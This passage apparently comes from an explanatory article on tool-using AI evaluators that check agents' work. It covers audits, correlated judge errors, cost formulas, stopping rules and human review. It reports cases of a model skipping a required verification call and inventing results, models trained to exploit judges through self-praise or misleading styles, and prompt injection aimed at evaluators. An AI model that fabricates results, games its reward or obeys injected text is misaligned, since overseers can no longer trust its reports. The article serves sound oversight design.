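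An evaluator may also skip a check and invent its result. The closest documented case, in *AgentAbstain* (2026), involves a worker rather than an evaluator. Gemini 3 Flash had instructions to call a verification tool before proceeding, but it made no tool calls and reported invented stock levels and an invented submission number. Software can catch this in an evaluator by rejecting any verdict whose log lacks the required calls.

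Rates of stopping too early are also hard to find, but one of Shi's sample runs shows how it could happen. The worker had to list every 2024 date in a folder of files, in chronological order. The judge opened three of the source files, compared four lines of the list, and noted that the order appeared to be chronological. That sample was too small to show that the whole list was in order or that no date was missing, both of which a short program could check.

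An evaluator can mistake good evidence on one point for proof of another that the evidence doesn't cover. In one *AgentAbstain* case, Gemini 3 Flash called a tool for verifying a person's wellness records. The tool did not test whether the person could have been in all the recorded places, but the model took its approval as proof that the records were consistent.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) reports a similar error in evaluators without tools. The study examined 53,447 criteria that an evaluator had marked as met but three stronger models had all rejected. In 33% of these cases, the criterion required two things and the evaluator accepted an answer that met only one. In another 21%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. Splitting "prices.csv exists and contains three correct prices" into separate checks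 would make the first error less likely.

Sometimes the evaluator has all the evidence but misapplies the requirement. One AJ-Bench task was to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The evaluator confirmed that the worker had moved only one copy from each pair. It considered the strict reading, that both copies had to move, but called the worker's reading "defensible" and passed the run. Many people would also keep one copy in place, so a clearer instruction would have helped more than another tool call.

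### When a tool's output misleads

An evaluator can read a tool's output carefully and still be wrong if the output misreports what the tool did. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found several such misreports in a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive held 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". Another tool reported searching the full text when it had read only the first million characters.

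Jeffries wrote false answers that matched these outputs, for example that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three models then judged whether the tool output supported each answer. For false answers about search coverage, totals and estimated page numbers, all 90 verdicts were "supported", but all 90 were "unsupported" when the output included the missing facts. Better wording helped much less when an answer confused a document's number with the number of a scanned page, reducing acceptance only from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30.

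The models read the output in their prompts instead of calling the tools, but calling the same tool again would have returned the same misleading text.

Jeffries also took 46 false answers that agents had written about coverage and totals, and varied the question and the evidence. The table shows how often the models accepted the answers.

| Question to the evaluator | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
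|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking evaluators whether a result was correct did not help unless they also had the missing facts. Adding those facts helped only partly when evaluators were asked whether the result was supported. A pipeline therefore needs tools that report their limits, including how many results they left out. Developers can test this by running a search that has more matches than the tool can return.

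### Auditing a verdict

Citations and logs show that an evaluator looked at something, but not that it drew the right conclusion. The log may also omit what a tool returned. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a logged summary can differ from what ran, so an evaluator may give credit for work that nobody did. In Shi's web tasks, the judge model summarised long pages and then worked from its summaries, so any mistake in a summary passed into the verdict. To catch such errors, an auditor needs the original page or command output.

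The audit itself is simple. For each conclusion, the auditor opens the observation that the evaluator cited and asks whether it shows what the evaluator concluded. Suppose the evaluator passes the grinder subtask with these four notes:

| Evaluator's conclusion | Observation it cites | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| The Tarn 40 costs $149 | Tarn's product page, opened during the check, shows $149 | Supported |
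| prices.csv contains all three prices | A folder listing that includes prices.csv | Not shown, because a listing doesn't give the contents |
| No other file changed | A comparison of the folder before and after the run | Supported |
| The worker contacted nobody | An empty outbox | Not shown, because the worker could have used a contact form |

Every observation in the table is genuine, and the pass verdict may be right, but the evaluator has established only two of its four conclusions. The auditor should have the evaluator go back, open the file and read the complete record of the run.

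*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) labels agents' checks of their own work by the command's output, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. If a printed file visibly contradicts a requirement, the check has exposed an error even if the agent didn't notice. A check that timed out or crashed for an unrelated reason has produced no result, so it can't count as a pass. An auditor can also separate conclusions that the evidence contradicts from those with no basis in it, as *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* does for workers' claims.

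An auditor who only compares the evaluator's conclusions with its observations will miss checks that the evaluator never made. To find these, the auditor has to start from the subtask's criteria and look for any that have no observation. The comparison will also miss a misleading tool, because the conclusion "exactly 20 documents" seems to match the tool's output, "Found 20 document(s)".

Teams that use audits to improve an evaluator should set some runs aside for a final test. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until the judge matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the judge matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

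### Errors that worker and evaluator share

A second model is a weak safeguard if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 models and nine sets of problems that had known answers. They measured how much a verifier improves on the solver's own accuracy:

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy}$$

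This is the improvement a pipeline would get if the worker could retry without limit until the evaluator accepted its answer. In the earlier table of 100 subtasks, the evaluator's precision was 90% and the worker completed 80% of the subtasks, so the gain would be 10 percentage points.

Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

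Shared errors may be only part of the explanation, because some reasoning models check their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The verifiers had no tools, so the results don't show how much outside evidence would reduce shared errors.

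*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves, most often for models from the same provider. According to Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the same paper also found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If every question had four options and errors were random, they would agree only a third of the time.

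*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested judges from three model families and found no significant preference for their own family's answers, after adjusting for question difficulty and answer quality. A pipeline team can check its own models for this bias with a test from *Verification Mirage* (2026). The test gives each verifier only wrong answers, some its own and some from other models, and measures whether it accepts its own more often, after adjusting for its general leniency.

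Song tested how much it helps to have a different model review the work. The test used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%.

However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. The gain may therefore have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from its being a different model from Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The reviewers also had different instructions, and Song had no raw output for the reviews by Claude, so the comparison is only rough.

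A different type of judge may repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these errors may come from unclear criteria or disagreements among the human raters, which changing the model would not fix.

In Jeffries's tests, models from different vendors accepted the same false answers because they all read the same tool output. Giving the evaluator different evidence may therefore help more than changing the model. For the archive, the evaluator could query the database for a count.

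### Risks of access

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so it can mistake part of the material for instructions. A web page, file or database entry might contain a sentence telling an evaluator to approve the work. You et al. list such instructions, known as prompt injection, among the main dangers of giving judges tools, and add that evaluators that share notes can pass the instructions on to one another. The worker's output can also contain them, perhaps because the worker accidentally copied them from a page. Published figures on how often this affects tool-using completion evaluators are hard to find.

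One defence is to keep the page's text away from the step that issues the verdict. A model opens Tarn's page and is allowed to return only a price, a currency and a date, which a program then compares with the worker's claim. A hostile page could still make the model return the wrong price. The method also suits checking a price better than answering an open question, such as whether a report is balanced.

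Checking can also change the environment. For example, opening an email may mark it as read. An evaluator could even break the condition it is supposed to check. If it confirmed the Tarn 40's price by asking the shop's chat assistant, it would reveal the buyer's interest to the seller, even though the worker had contacted nobody.

Read-only tools remove many of these risks. An evaluator that can read prices.csv but not write to it can't damage the file. A browser is harder to restrict, because following a link can confirm a subscription or cancel an order. Read-only access also doesn't stop an evaluator from putting private information into a search query.

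Some criteria can't be judged only by searching a record of what happened. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluated characters in a life-simulation game against criteria such as how they handle conflict. An evaluator that could search the recorded events identified only 46 of 144 failures, or 32%. Another evaluator played a family member and created the situations it needed, for example by asking a character for a favour. It identified 87, or 60%. The first evaluator did not wrongly pass all 98 failures it missed. It often answered that it had too little evidence, which also counted as a miss.

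Ryu's team gave the acting evaluator read-only tools for planning and let it affect the game only through actions any character could take. Those actions harm nobody in a game, but on a live service the same approach might mean placing a test order with a real shop, so the evaluator should act in an isolated copy of the service.

A copy of the worker's environment lets an evaluator run code or click buttons without changing the original. But the copy may be out of date or lack the outside services that the worker used. For example, a payment that succeeds with a simulated bank could fail with the real one. The copy also needs its own network restrictions, or a test inside it could still send a real email.

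A list of allowed sites can limit the evaluator to Tarn's shop and the manufacturer's website. This reduces exposure to hostile pages, but customer reviews on an allowed site can still contain hostile text, and the list may exclude the one source that would reveal an error. You et al. also recommend explicit stopping rules and a way to pass a case to a person when the evaluator can't settle it safely.

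### When verdicts become training rewards

A pipeline that retries rejected work favours whatever its evaluator accepts. If the evaluator wrongly accepts 40% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, a worker that cannot do the subtask would still pass within three attempts 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78).

Training makes this pressure much stronger. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's verdicts can serve as the reward, so if the evaluator consistently accepts a certain kind of bad work, the model can learn to produce it.

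Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with either a weaker evaluator (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Both evaluators scored answers to medical and science questions against rubrics, without tools. Three other models that were not used in the training served as a reference panel.

At regular intervals, the team looked at the criteria that the training evaluator had just begun to mark as met, and calculated what share of them the whole panel rejected:

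$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the evaluator has newly marked the criterion as met, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

With the weaker evaluator, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The weaker evaluator's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With the stronger evaluator, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker evaluator peaked and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the stronger one was still improving at the end of training.

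Even the stronger evaluator could not make up for gaps in the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that a rubric-based judge in the study preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something. The trained model's answers became more complete but less concise and less accurate.

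*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a more optimistic result from experiments that added random errors to the verdicts used to train a model on programming tasks. With false accept and false reject rates of 5%, the model's best test score was 0.892. With both rates at 30%, it was still 0.869. At 50%, the verdicts carry no information about correctness, so the best score of 0.781 may be roughly what the model could achieve without useful feedback. Most of the figures come from a single run each.

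The two results are compatible, because a model can't learn to exploit errors that occur at random. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) examined errors that a model can repeat, multiplying how often the model produced a type of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, a type that makes up 1% of the output and passes 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. A type that makes up 3% and passes 30% of the time earns about 2.3, so the model should learn it first even though the judge accepts it less often.

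In all 12 main runs where a type of answer spread, this product identified the first type to do so. The judge's false accept rate alone identified it in only 6. On hard problems, the more accurate of two related judges led to exploitation in all three runs and the other in only one, because the more accurate judge was more easily fooled by the particular answers the model was producing. Lyu and colleagues had planted those answers in the model's earlier training. Without that planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps, so the study is better evidence of which flaw a model will find than of how often models find one unaided.

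Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased the judge by giving answers a bonus for a feature such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Completion checks could have the same problem, since many evaluators already give too much credit to confident claims of success.

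Judges that reason at length can also be misled. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that models trained with such judges also earned high scores from a stronger judge, partly by learning to write a certain style of misleading answer (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). Answers in this style also misled GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular public benchmark. A separate model that plays no part in training is therefore a useful check, but it may have the same weakness.

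Developers can repair some flaws when they find them. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code-like text, which led the judge to accept failed work. Adding a style check stopped this. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. It also describes a method that leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice.

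Evaluators that inspect the environment are harder to persuade with words alone. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes one that gives more precise rewards because it tests the state of the live environment. But a worker can learn during training to exploit what such a check leaves out. If the reward depends only on whether prices.csv contains three numbers, the worker can earn it without looking up any prices.

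## What checking costs and when to use tools

Checking a subtask can cost more than doing it. The evaluator uses tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and may also run up fees for services such as search. The pipeline waits while the evaluator works. Someone has to connect the tools and build a safe copy of the environment, and every false reject causes an unnecessary retry. You et al. add that costs and delays compound when one check depends on the result of another.

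### Measured costs

DevAI provides an early comparison, at 2024 prices. Zhuge and colleagues had three experts judge the work of three coding agents, which took 86.5 hours. At $15 an hour, a low wage for experts, their time would cost $1,297.50. The tool-using evaluator cost $30.58 and took 118 minutes, while the plain judge cost $29.63 and took 11 minutes. Checking with tools took almost eleven times as long but cost only 3% more. The prices were close because the tool-using evaluator picked out the relevant files, while the plain judge had to read much more text. Either one cost between 3 and 8 cents per requirement, depending on whether the totals cover one coding agent or all three.

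Web research can cost far more, as with the $1.16 per claim that Huang and colleagues paid to check research reports.

More expensive checks are not always better. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested ways of detecting faulty references. Rule-based programs cost a fraction of a cent per reference, and a single model call cost a few cents. Letting the model use a reference-checking program multiplied the cost by 2.2 for GPT-5.1 and 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models then caught more faulty references but also flagged more good ones. The program alone achieved a similar balance.

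*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figures, from tests that added one evaluator to one step of a pipeline. In the worst cases, the delay was 28.9 times as long and the cost 53.2 times as high as for the step alone. Some of the checking methods had several models debate an answer, or sampled many answers and took the majority, so a single pass-or-fail call would cost much less. Some of the extra checking also lowered accuracy.

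### Weighing a check against a missed failure

Whether a check is worth its price depends mainly on what a missed failure would cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the worker completes the subtask, $a$ the false accept rate, $b$ the false reject rate, $c$ the price of the check, $R$ the cost of a retry, and $L$ the loss from a failure that gets through. The expected cost per subtask is

$$c + (1-p)\left[aL + (1-a)R\right] + pbR$$

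The middle term covers failed subtasks, which cost $L$ if the evaluator accepts them and $R$ if it rejects them. The last term is the cost of repeating work that was already complete. The formula assumes that a retry always succeeds.

Suppose the worker succeeds 80% of the time and a retry costs $1. A text check costs 1 cent, with a false accept rate of 30% and a false reject rate of 5%. A tool check costs 25 cents, with rates of 5% and 8%. All these numbers are invented. For a loss of $20, the text check gives

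$$0.01 + 0.2\,(0.30 \times 20 + 0.70 \times 1) + 0.8 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 1.39$$

The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Loss from a missed failure | No check | Text check | Tool check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.40 | $0.31 | $0.52 |
| $20 | $4.00 | $1.39 | $0.70 |

The tool check halves the cost when a missed failure is expensive and wastes money when it is cheap. With subscripts for the two checks, they cost the same when

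$$L = R + \frac{(c_{\text{tool}} - c_{\text{text}}) + pR\,(b_{\text{tool}} - b_{\text{text}})}{(1-p)(a_{\text{text}} - a_{\text{tool}})}$$

which here is about $6.28. Below about $1.36, the cheapest choice is not to check at all. A buyer choosing one coffee grinder might lose a few dollars through a wrong price, so the text check could be enough. If the same file decides an order for 500 grinders, the tool check easily pays for itself.

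The break-even loss also depends on the worker's reliability. It rises to about $22 if the worker completes 95% of its subtasks, because there are fewer failures to catch, and falls to about $3 if the worker completes only half.

Real tools may reduce false accepts much less than the tool in this example. With the same invented prices and the average error rates that Shi and colleagues measured on AJ-Bench, the break-even loss would be about $7 for GPT-5 mini and $13 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Much of the benefit would come from fewer needless retries. A team should estimate these rates on its own subtasks, because a small change in the false accept rate can outweigh the price of the check.

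Suppose the pipeline runs the text check three times and requires three passes. If the errors are independent, the false accept rate falls to 0.3³, or 2.7%, while the false reject rate rises to 14%. With a loss of $20, the formula gives an expected cost of $0.45, well below that of the tool check.

But the errors are rarely independent. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) accounts for this by giving each piece of work its own chance $U$ of passing a single check. The chance that failed work passes $t$ checks is then the average of $U^t$ over all failed work. If every failure has a 30% chance of passing each check, only 2.7% of failures pass three checks. If instead 30% of failures can't be detected from the text and always pass, while the rest are always caught, the false accept rate stays at 30% however often the judge rereads the text. Mohammadi's majority votes were close to the second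 case, because most of the misses occurred in all three verdicts.

### How errors build up over a chain

Retries can also fail. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* analyses a worker that keeps trying until the evaluator accepts its work. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the evaluator accepts an attempt with probability

$$s = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

The worker then needs $1/s$ attempts on average, and the accepted work is wrong with probability

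$$q = \frac{(1-p)a}{s}$$

With the invented rates, the text check leads to 1.22 attempts per subtask and the tool check to 1.34. The break-even loss rises from $6.28 to about $7.43 because the tool check is stricter and causes more retries, each of which the evaluator has to check.

An accepted subtask is sound with probability 0.927 after the text check and 0.987 after the tool check. This gap grows over a chain of subtasks. If errors are independent, ten accepted subtasks in a row are all sound with probability $(1-q)^{10}$, where $q$ is the probability that an accepted subtask is unsound. That is about 0.47 for the text check and 0.87 for the tool check.

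A chain is more likely to be completely sound when errors occur together. If one misunderstanding either spoils all ten subtasks or none, the text check leaves all ten sound 93% of the time instead of 47%, but every subtask in a bad run is wrong. If errors are spread so that no chain contains more than one, all ten are sound only 27% of the time. The tool check's range is 87% to 99%, so it does better in both cases and its results depend less on how errors are distributed.

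Errors can also pass from one subtask to the next, as when a worker copies a wrong price from prices.csv into a report. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a long chain in which each step introduces a new error with probability $g$ and a check removes an inherited error with probability $\rho$. The share of corrupted steps settles at

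$$m = \frac{g}{g + \rho - g\rho}$$

If 5% of steps introduce an error and nothing is checked, every step is eventually corrupted. A check that removes half of inherited errors leaves 9.5% of steps corrupted, and one that removes 90% leaves 5.5%. Even a perfect check leaves 5%, because in this model it doesn't remove errors that the current step introduces. An expensive check of the inputs is therefore worth much more where inherited errors are common than where the worker makes most of the errors itself.

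Ro and colleagues found that later steps in a pipeline often correct an error made in the middle. A job can therefore succeed even when some subtasks were done wrong, which the ten-subtask calculation doesn't allow for.

### Choosing which tool to use

You et al. describe four ways in which evaluators choose tools. Some follow a fixed rule based on the type of question, using web search for a factual claim and a code interpreter for a program. Others start from the text and use a tool only if the evidence there is weak. A third group chooses each check based on the result of the last one. For example, an evaluator that finds an unexpected date in a file might look in the run's record for the action that wrote it. The most active evaluators create new evidence, for example by writing a test for a program or clicking through an application to see how it behaves.

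Fixed rules are the easiest to audit and suit subtasks whose evidence is in a known place, as in the grinder example. Starting from the text would be risky there, because a confident reply could make the evidence seem strong enough.

A rule for when to use tools can still lead to the wrong tool. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 errors that their system made after using tools on chat and safety questions. In 9 of them, it had chosen an unsuitable tool. For example, on some dangerous requests it checked the facts in both answers and preferred the more accurate one, when it should have preferred the refusal. The ordinary judge without tools also got 18 of the 30 wrong, including 6 of those 9. Findeis and colleagues recommend limiting each tool to a narrow set of tasks where it is known to help.

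A system can also learn which evaluator to use. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a system that has several evaluators, which differ in price and accuracy, and a more expensive source of correct verdicts. The system occasionally consults that source, learns which evaluator suits each kind of answer, and aims to keep false accepts and false rejects below limits the designer sets. In a live pipeline, the source of correct verdicts would often be a person.

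When a pipeline uses tools only for a second look, it should recheck the text check's passes, including confident ones, if the subtask has high stakes. In the invented example, 22% of the text check's fails are wrong, compared with 7% of its passes, but a wrong fail costs only a $1 retry. If a missed failure costs $20, rechecking a pass would save about $1.25 on average, before paying for the check. Rechecking a fail would save about 20 cents on average in avoided retries but lose about 74 cents, because the tool check would pass some work that had really failed. These figures assume that the tool check has the same error rates whichever verdict the text check gave.

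### When to stop checking

The simplest stopping rule is to finish a list of checks, and the next simplest is to limit the number of turns. On AJ-Bench, most of the benefit came within the first few turns. You et al. also describe evaluators that stop when several judges agree, when another round leaves the verdict unchanged, or when the evidence seems sufficient. They warn that these signals alone don't show how likely the verdict is to be right. Judges that have all read the same outdated page, for example, can quickly agree on a wrong verdict.

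The evaluator can stop checking once no remaining check could change the verdict. If prices.csv lacks the third grinder, the subtask has failed, and the evaluator doesn't need to load Tarn's page. It may still be worth finishing the quick checks so that the worker can fix every fault in one retry. Passing a subtask takes more work than failing it, because the evaluator needs evidence for every required criterion.

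### Stopping a failing run early

Each step of a long run costs money, so a pipeline can save money by stopping runs that are going to fail. But a run that would succeed may also look bad for a while. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method that limits how often such runs are stopped by mistake. It works with any evaluator that scores the run after each action.

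Stopping a run whenever its score falls below a fixed level doesn't work well, because a run with 20 actions has 20 chances to get a low score. Making the scores accurate as probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an evaluator correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. Rejecting every run with a chance of 1% or less would still throw away about half of the successful runs, because so many runs have the low score.

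E-valuator instead compares the whole sequence of scores so far with those from past runs. After step $t$, it calculates

$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}{p_1(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}$$

where $S_1, \ldots, S_t$ are the scores, $p_0$ is how likely that sequence is in a run that fails, and $p_1$ is how likely it is in a run that succeeds. A large ratio is evidence of failure. In practice, a simple classifier trained on past runs estimates the ratio.

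To choose the threshold, the method records the highest ratio reached by each run in a separate set of successful runs. Using the highest ratio accounts for the ratio being checked repeatedly during a run. The method then sets the threshold high enough that, with a chosen level of confidence, no more than a chosen share of successful runs will ever cross it. To keep wrong stops below 5% with 95% confidence, the team needs at least 59 successful runs for this step, and with fewer the method never stops a run. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled runs were enough for good results overall.

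E-valuator was tested with three agents on six sets of maths problems and factual questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, it was allowed to stop up to 40% of successful runs. It stopped 31% of them, along with 78% of the failing runs. A fixed cut-off on the raw scores stopped 84% of the failing runs but also 60% of the successful ones.

The savings were modest. On a set of competition maths problems, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. That is about 14% fewer correct answers, so each correct answer took almost as many tokens as before. Other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy. In the paper's best reported case, the agent kept 90% of its accuracy with 80% of the tokens. Using the saved tokens for new attempts might give better results, but the experiments didn't include retries.

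The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the labelled ones, so a team that changes the worker, the evaluator or the kind of subtask needs to collect new labels. It also covers only false rejects, so an evaluator that gives high scores to confident failures will still accept them. A designer could reverse the test to limit missed failures instead.

### Where to put the checks

A pipeline can check every subtask, check only before actions that it cannot undo, or wait until the end. Checking only at the end needs one verdict, but a failure may mean repeating the whole job. Suppose a job has ten subtasks that must all be right, and each costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. A single run then succeeds only 11% of the time, so even with a perfect, free check at the end, the pipeline would need about nine runs on average, or $93. Checking every subtask with the invented tool check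 costs about $17 and gets all ten right 87% of the time. The savings would be smaller if the final evaluator could identify the faulty subtask, or if later steps corrected some of the errors.

Checking everything can also be wasteful. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements on 500 software repair tasks. Its evaluator picks the best of three possible next actions, or of three complete runs, rather than passing or failing finished work. The table shows results for the worker model MiniMax-M2.7.

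| What the evaluator compares | Tasks solved | Total cost, relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Actions at every step, judged by the worker's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Actions at every step, judged by a small model | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Actions at selected steps, judged by a trained small model | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Three complete runs, judged by the worker's own model | 75.9% | 3.50 |

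In the selective arrangement, the small model first scores the worker's proposed action and requests alternatives only if the score is low, which happened at 3.4% of steps. The differences in the number of tasks solved are close to the reported margins of error. The differences in cost are large, though they would shrink somewhat if they included the cost of running the small model, which the team counted as free. The selective approach also worked with a second worker, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raising its result from 72.6% to 74.3% at 13% higher cost.

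Choosing between complete runs had the most room for improvement. An evaluator that always picked a successful run when there was one would have solved 82.2% of the tasks, but the judge often failed to recognise successful runs.

In an earlier test, Zou and colleagues compared actions only at the steps where the agent was finishing its work. This solved 76.6% of the tasks at 1.29 times the original cost, while checking every step solved 76.0% at 2.32 times the original cost. Checks at regular intervals didn't help as much, so when the checks happen matters more than how many there are.

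Ro and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing a step's instructions, removing its context or replacing its output with a faulty one, then measuring how much worse the final result got. Across more than 100 pipelines, errors in the last step did the most harm, followed by errors in the first, where a misread instruction can affect everything after it. Steps that combined several inputs were also vulnerable. When the budget is limited, they therefore prioritize the last step, then the first, then the steps with the most inputs.

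Their system, Sherlock, also avoids some of the delay by starting the next step while the evaluator is still working. If the evaluator changes the output substantially, the pipeline repeats the affected steps. Starting early cut running time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting. This approach suits pipelines whose checks rarely change anything, and for instructions, code and maths, most of Ro's evaluators left well over half of the outputs unchanged.

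A pipeline can't go back once the next step has sent an email or paid a supplier. The loss $L$ rises sharply at that point, so the pipeline should wait for the verdict before taking such a step, even if it runs ahead elsewhere. In the grinder example, a check after the run could find a message to a seller but couldn't unsend it. The pipeline has to block such messages before they go out, which a simple program can do with almost no compute.

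Neither Zou's nor Ro's team tested a pipeline that checks only before irreversible actions. Im's gates came closest. They checked each proposed database change before it took effect, but did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. A well-timed check still needs the right evidence, and a check just before a payment also has to cover the earlier subtasks the payment depends on, including the price, recipient and approval. For many office jobs, it would be reasonable to run lightweight programmatic checks after every subtask and more resource-intensive tool checks before irreversible actions and at the end.

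### Undecided verdicts and human review

Sometimes the evaluator can't find enough evidence for either verdict. If it has to pass or fail the subtask anyway, it may let a failure through or make the worker repeat an action that already succeeded. A third verdict, "undecided", lets the pipeline hold the subtask and address whatever is preventing a decision. If Tarn's page failed to load, the evaluator can try again later. If two reliable sources disagree, it can look for a third. If the instruction has two sensible readings, more searching won't help, and the person who gave the instruction has to choose one.

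An evaluator can look accurate by deciding only easy cases. You et al. therefore recommend reporting how many cases it decides along with its accuracy on them. An evaluator that decides 60 of 100 subtasks and gets 57 right is 95% accurate on those 60, but the other 40 still need to be checked.

The earlier formula can be extended to show when that attention should come from a person. Suppose the evaluator puts the chance that the work is complete at $r$. Accepting the work costs $(1-r)L$ on average, and a retry costs $R$. A reviewer costs $h$, plus a retry if the work turns out to be incomplete. If the reviewer is always right and retries always succeed, review is the cheapest choice when

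$$\frac{h}{R} < r < 1 - \frac{h}{L-R}$$

If a review costs $2, a retry costs $10 and accepting unfinished work loses $200, the pipeline should send a person every subtask with a 20% to 99% chance of being done. If a retry costs only $1, the pipeline should never use human review, because repeating the work is cheaper. Human review therefore makes most sense when retries are expensive, risky or have already failed.

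This calculation depends on an accurate estimate of $r$, and evaluators can be wrong even when their confidence is high. Mohammadi's judge, for example, passed a false cancellation with a confidence of 0.92. A team can test the estimates by having people also review a random sample of confident passes. Without this review, the team would miss the failures that its evaluator passes with high confidence.

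People can also filter out false rejects, which matters most when the worker is very reliable. If the worker completes 98% of its subtasks, 78% of the subtasks that the hypothetical text check fails are actually complete, compared with 22% if the worker completes 80%. Similarly, *HALLMARK* concludes that its model-based reference checks are worth using mainly where bad references are common or where a person reviews the flagged ones.

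A reviewer needs the disputed criterion, the evidence for and against its being met, and a note of what the evaluator couldn't establish. A reviewer given only the worker's reply is in the same position as a fixed-context judge. Reviewers make mistakes even with good evidence, as DevAI's experts did before they discussed their disagreements.
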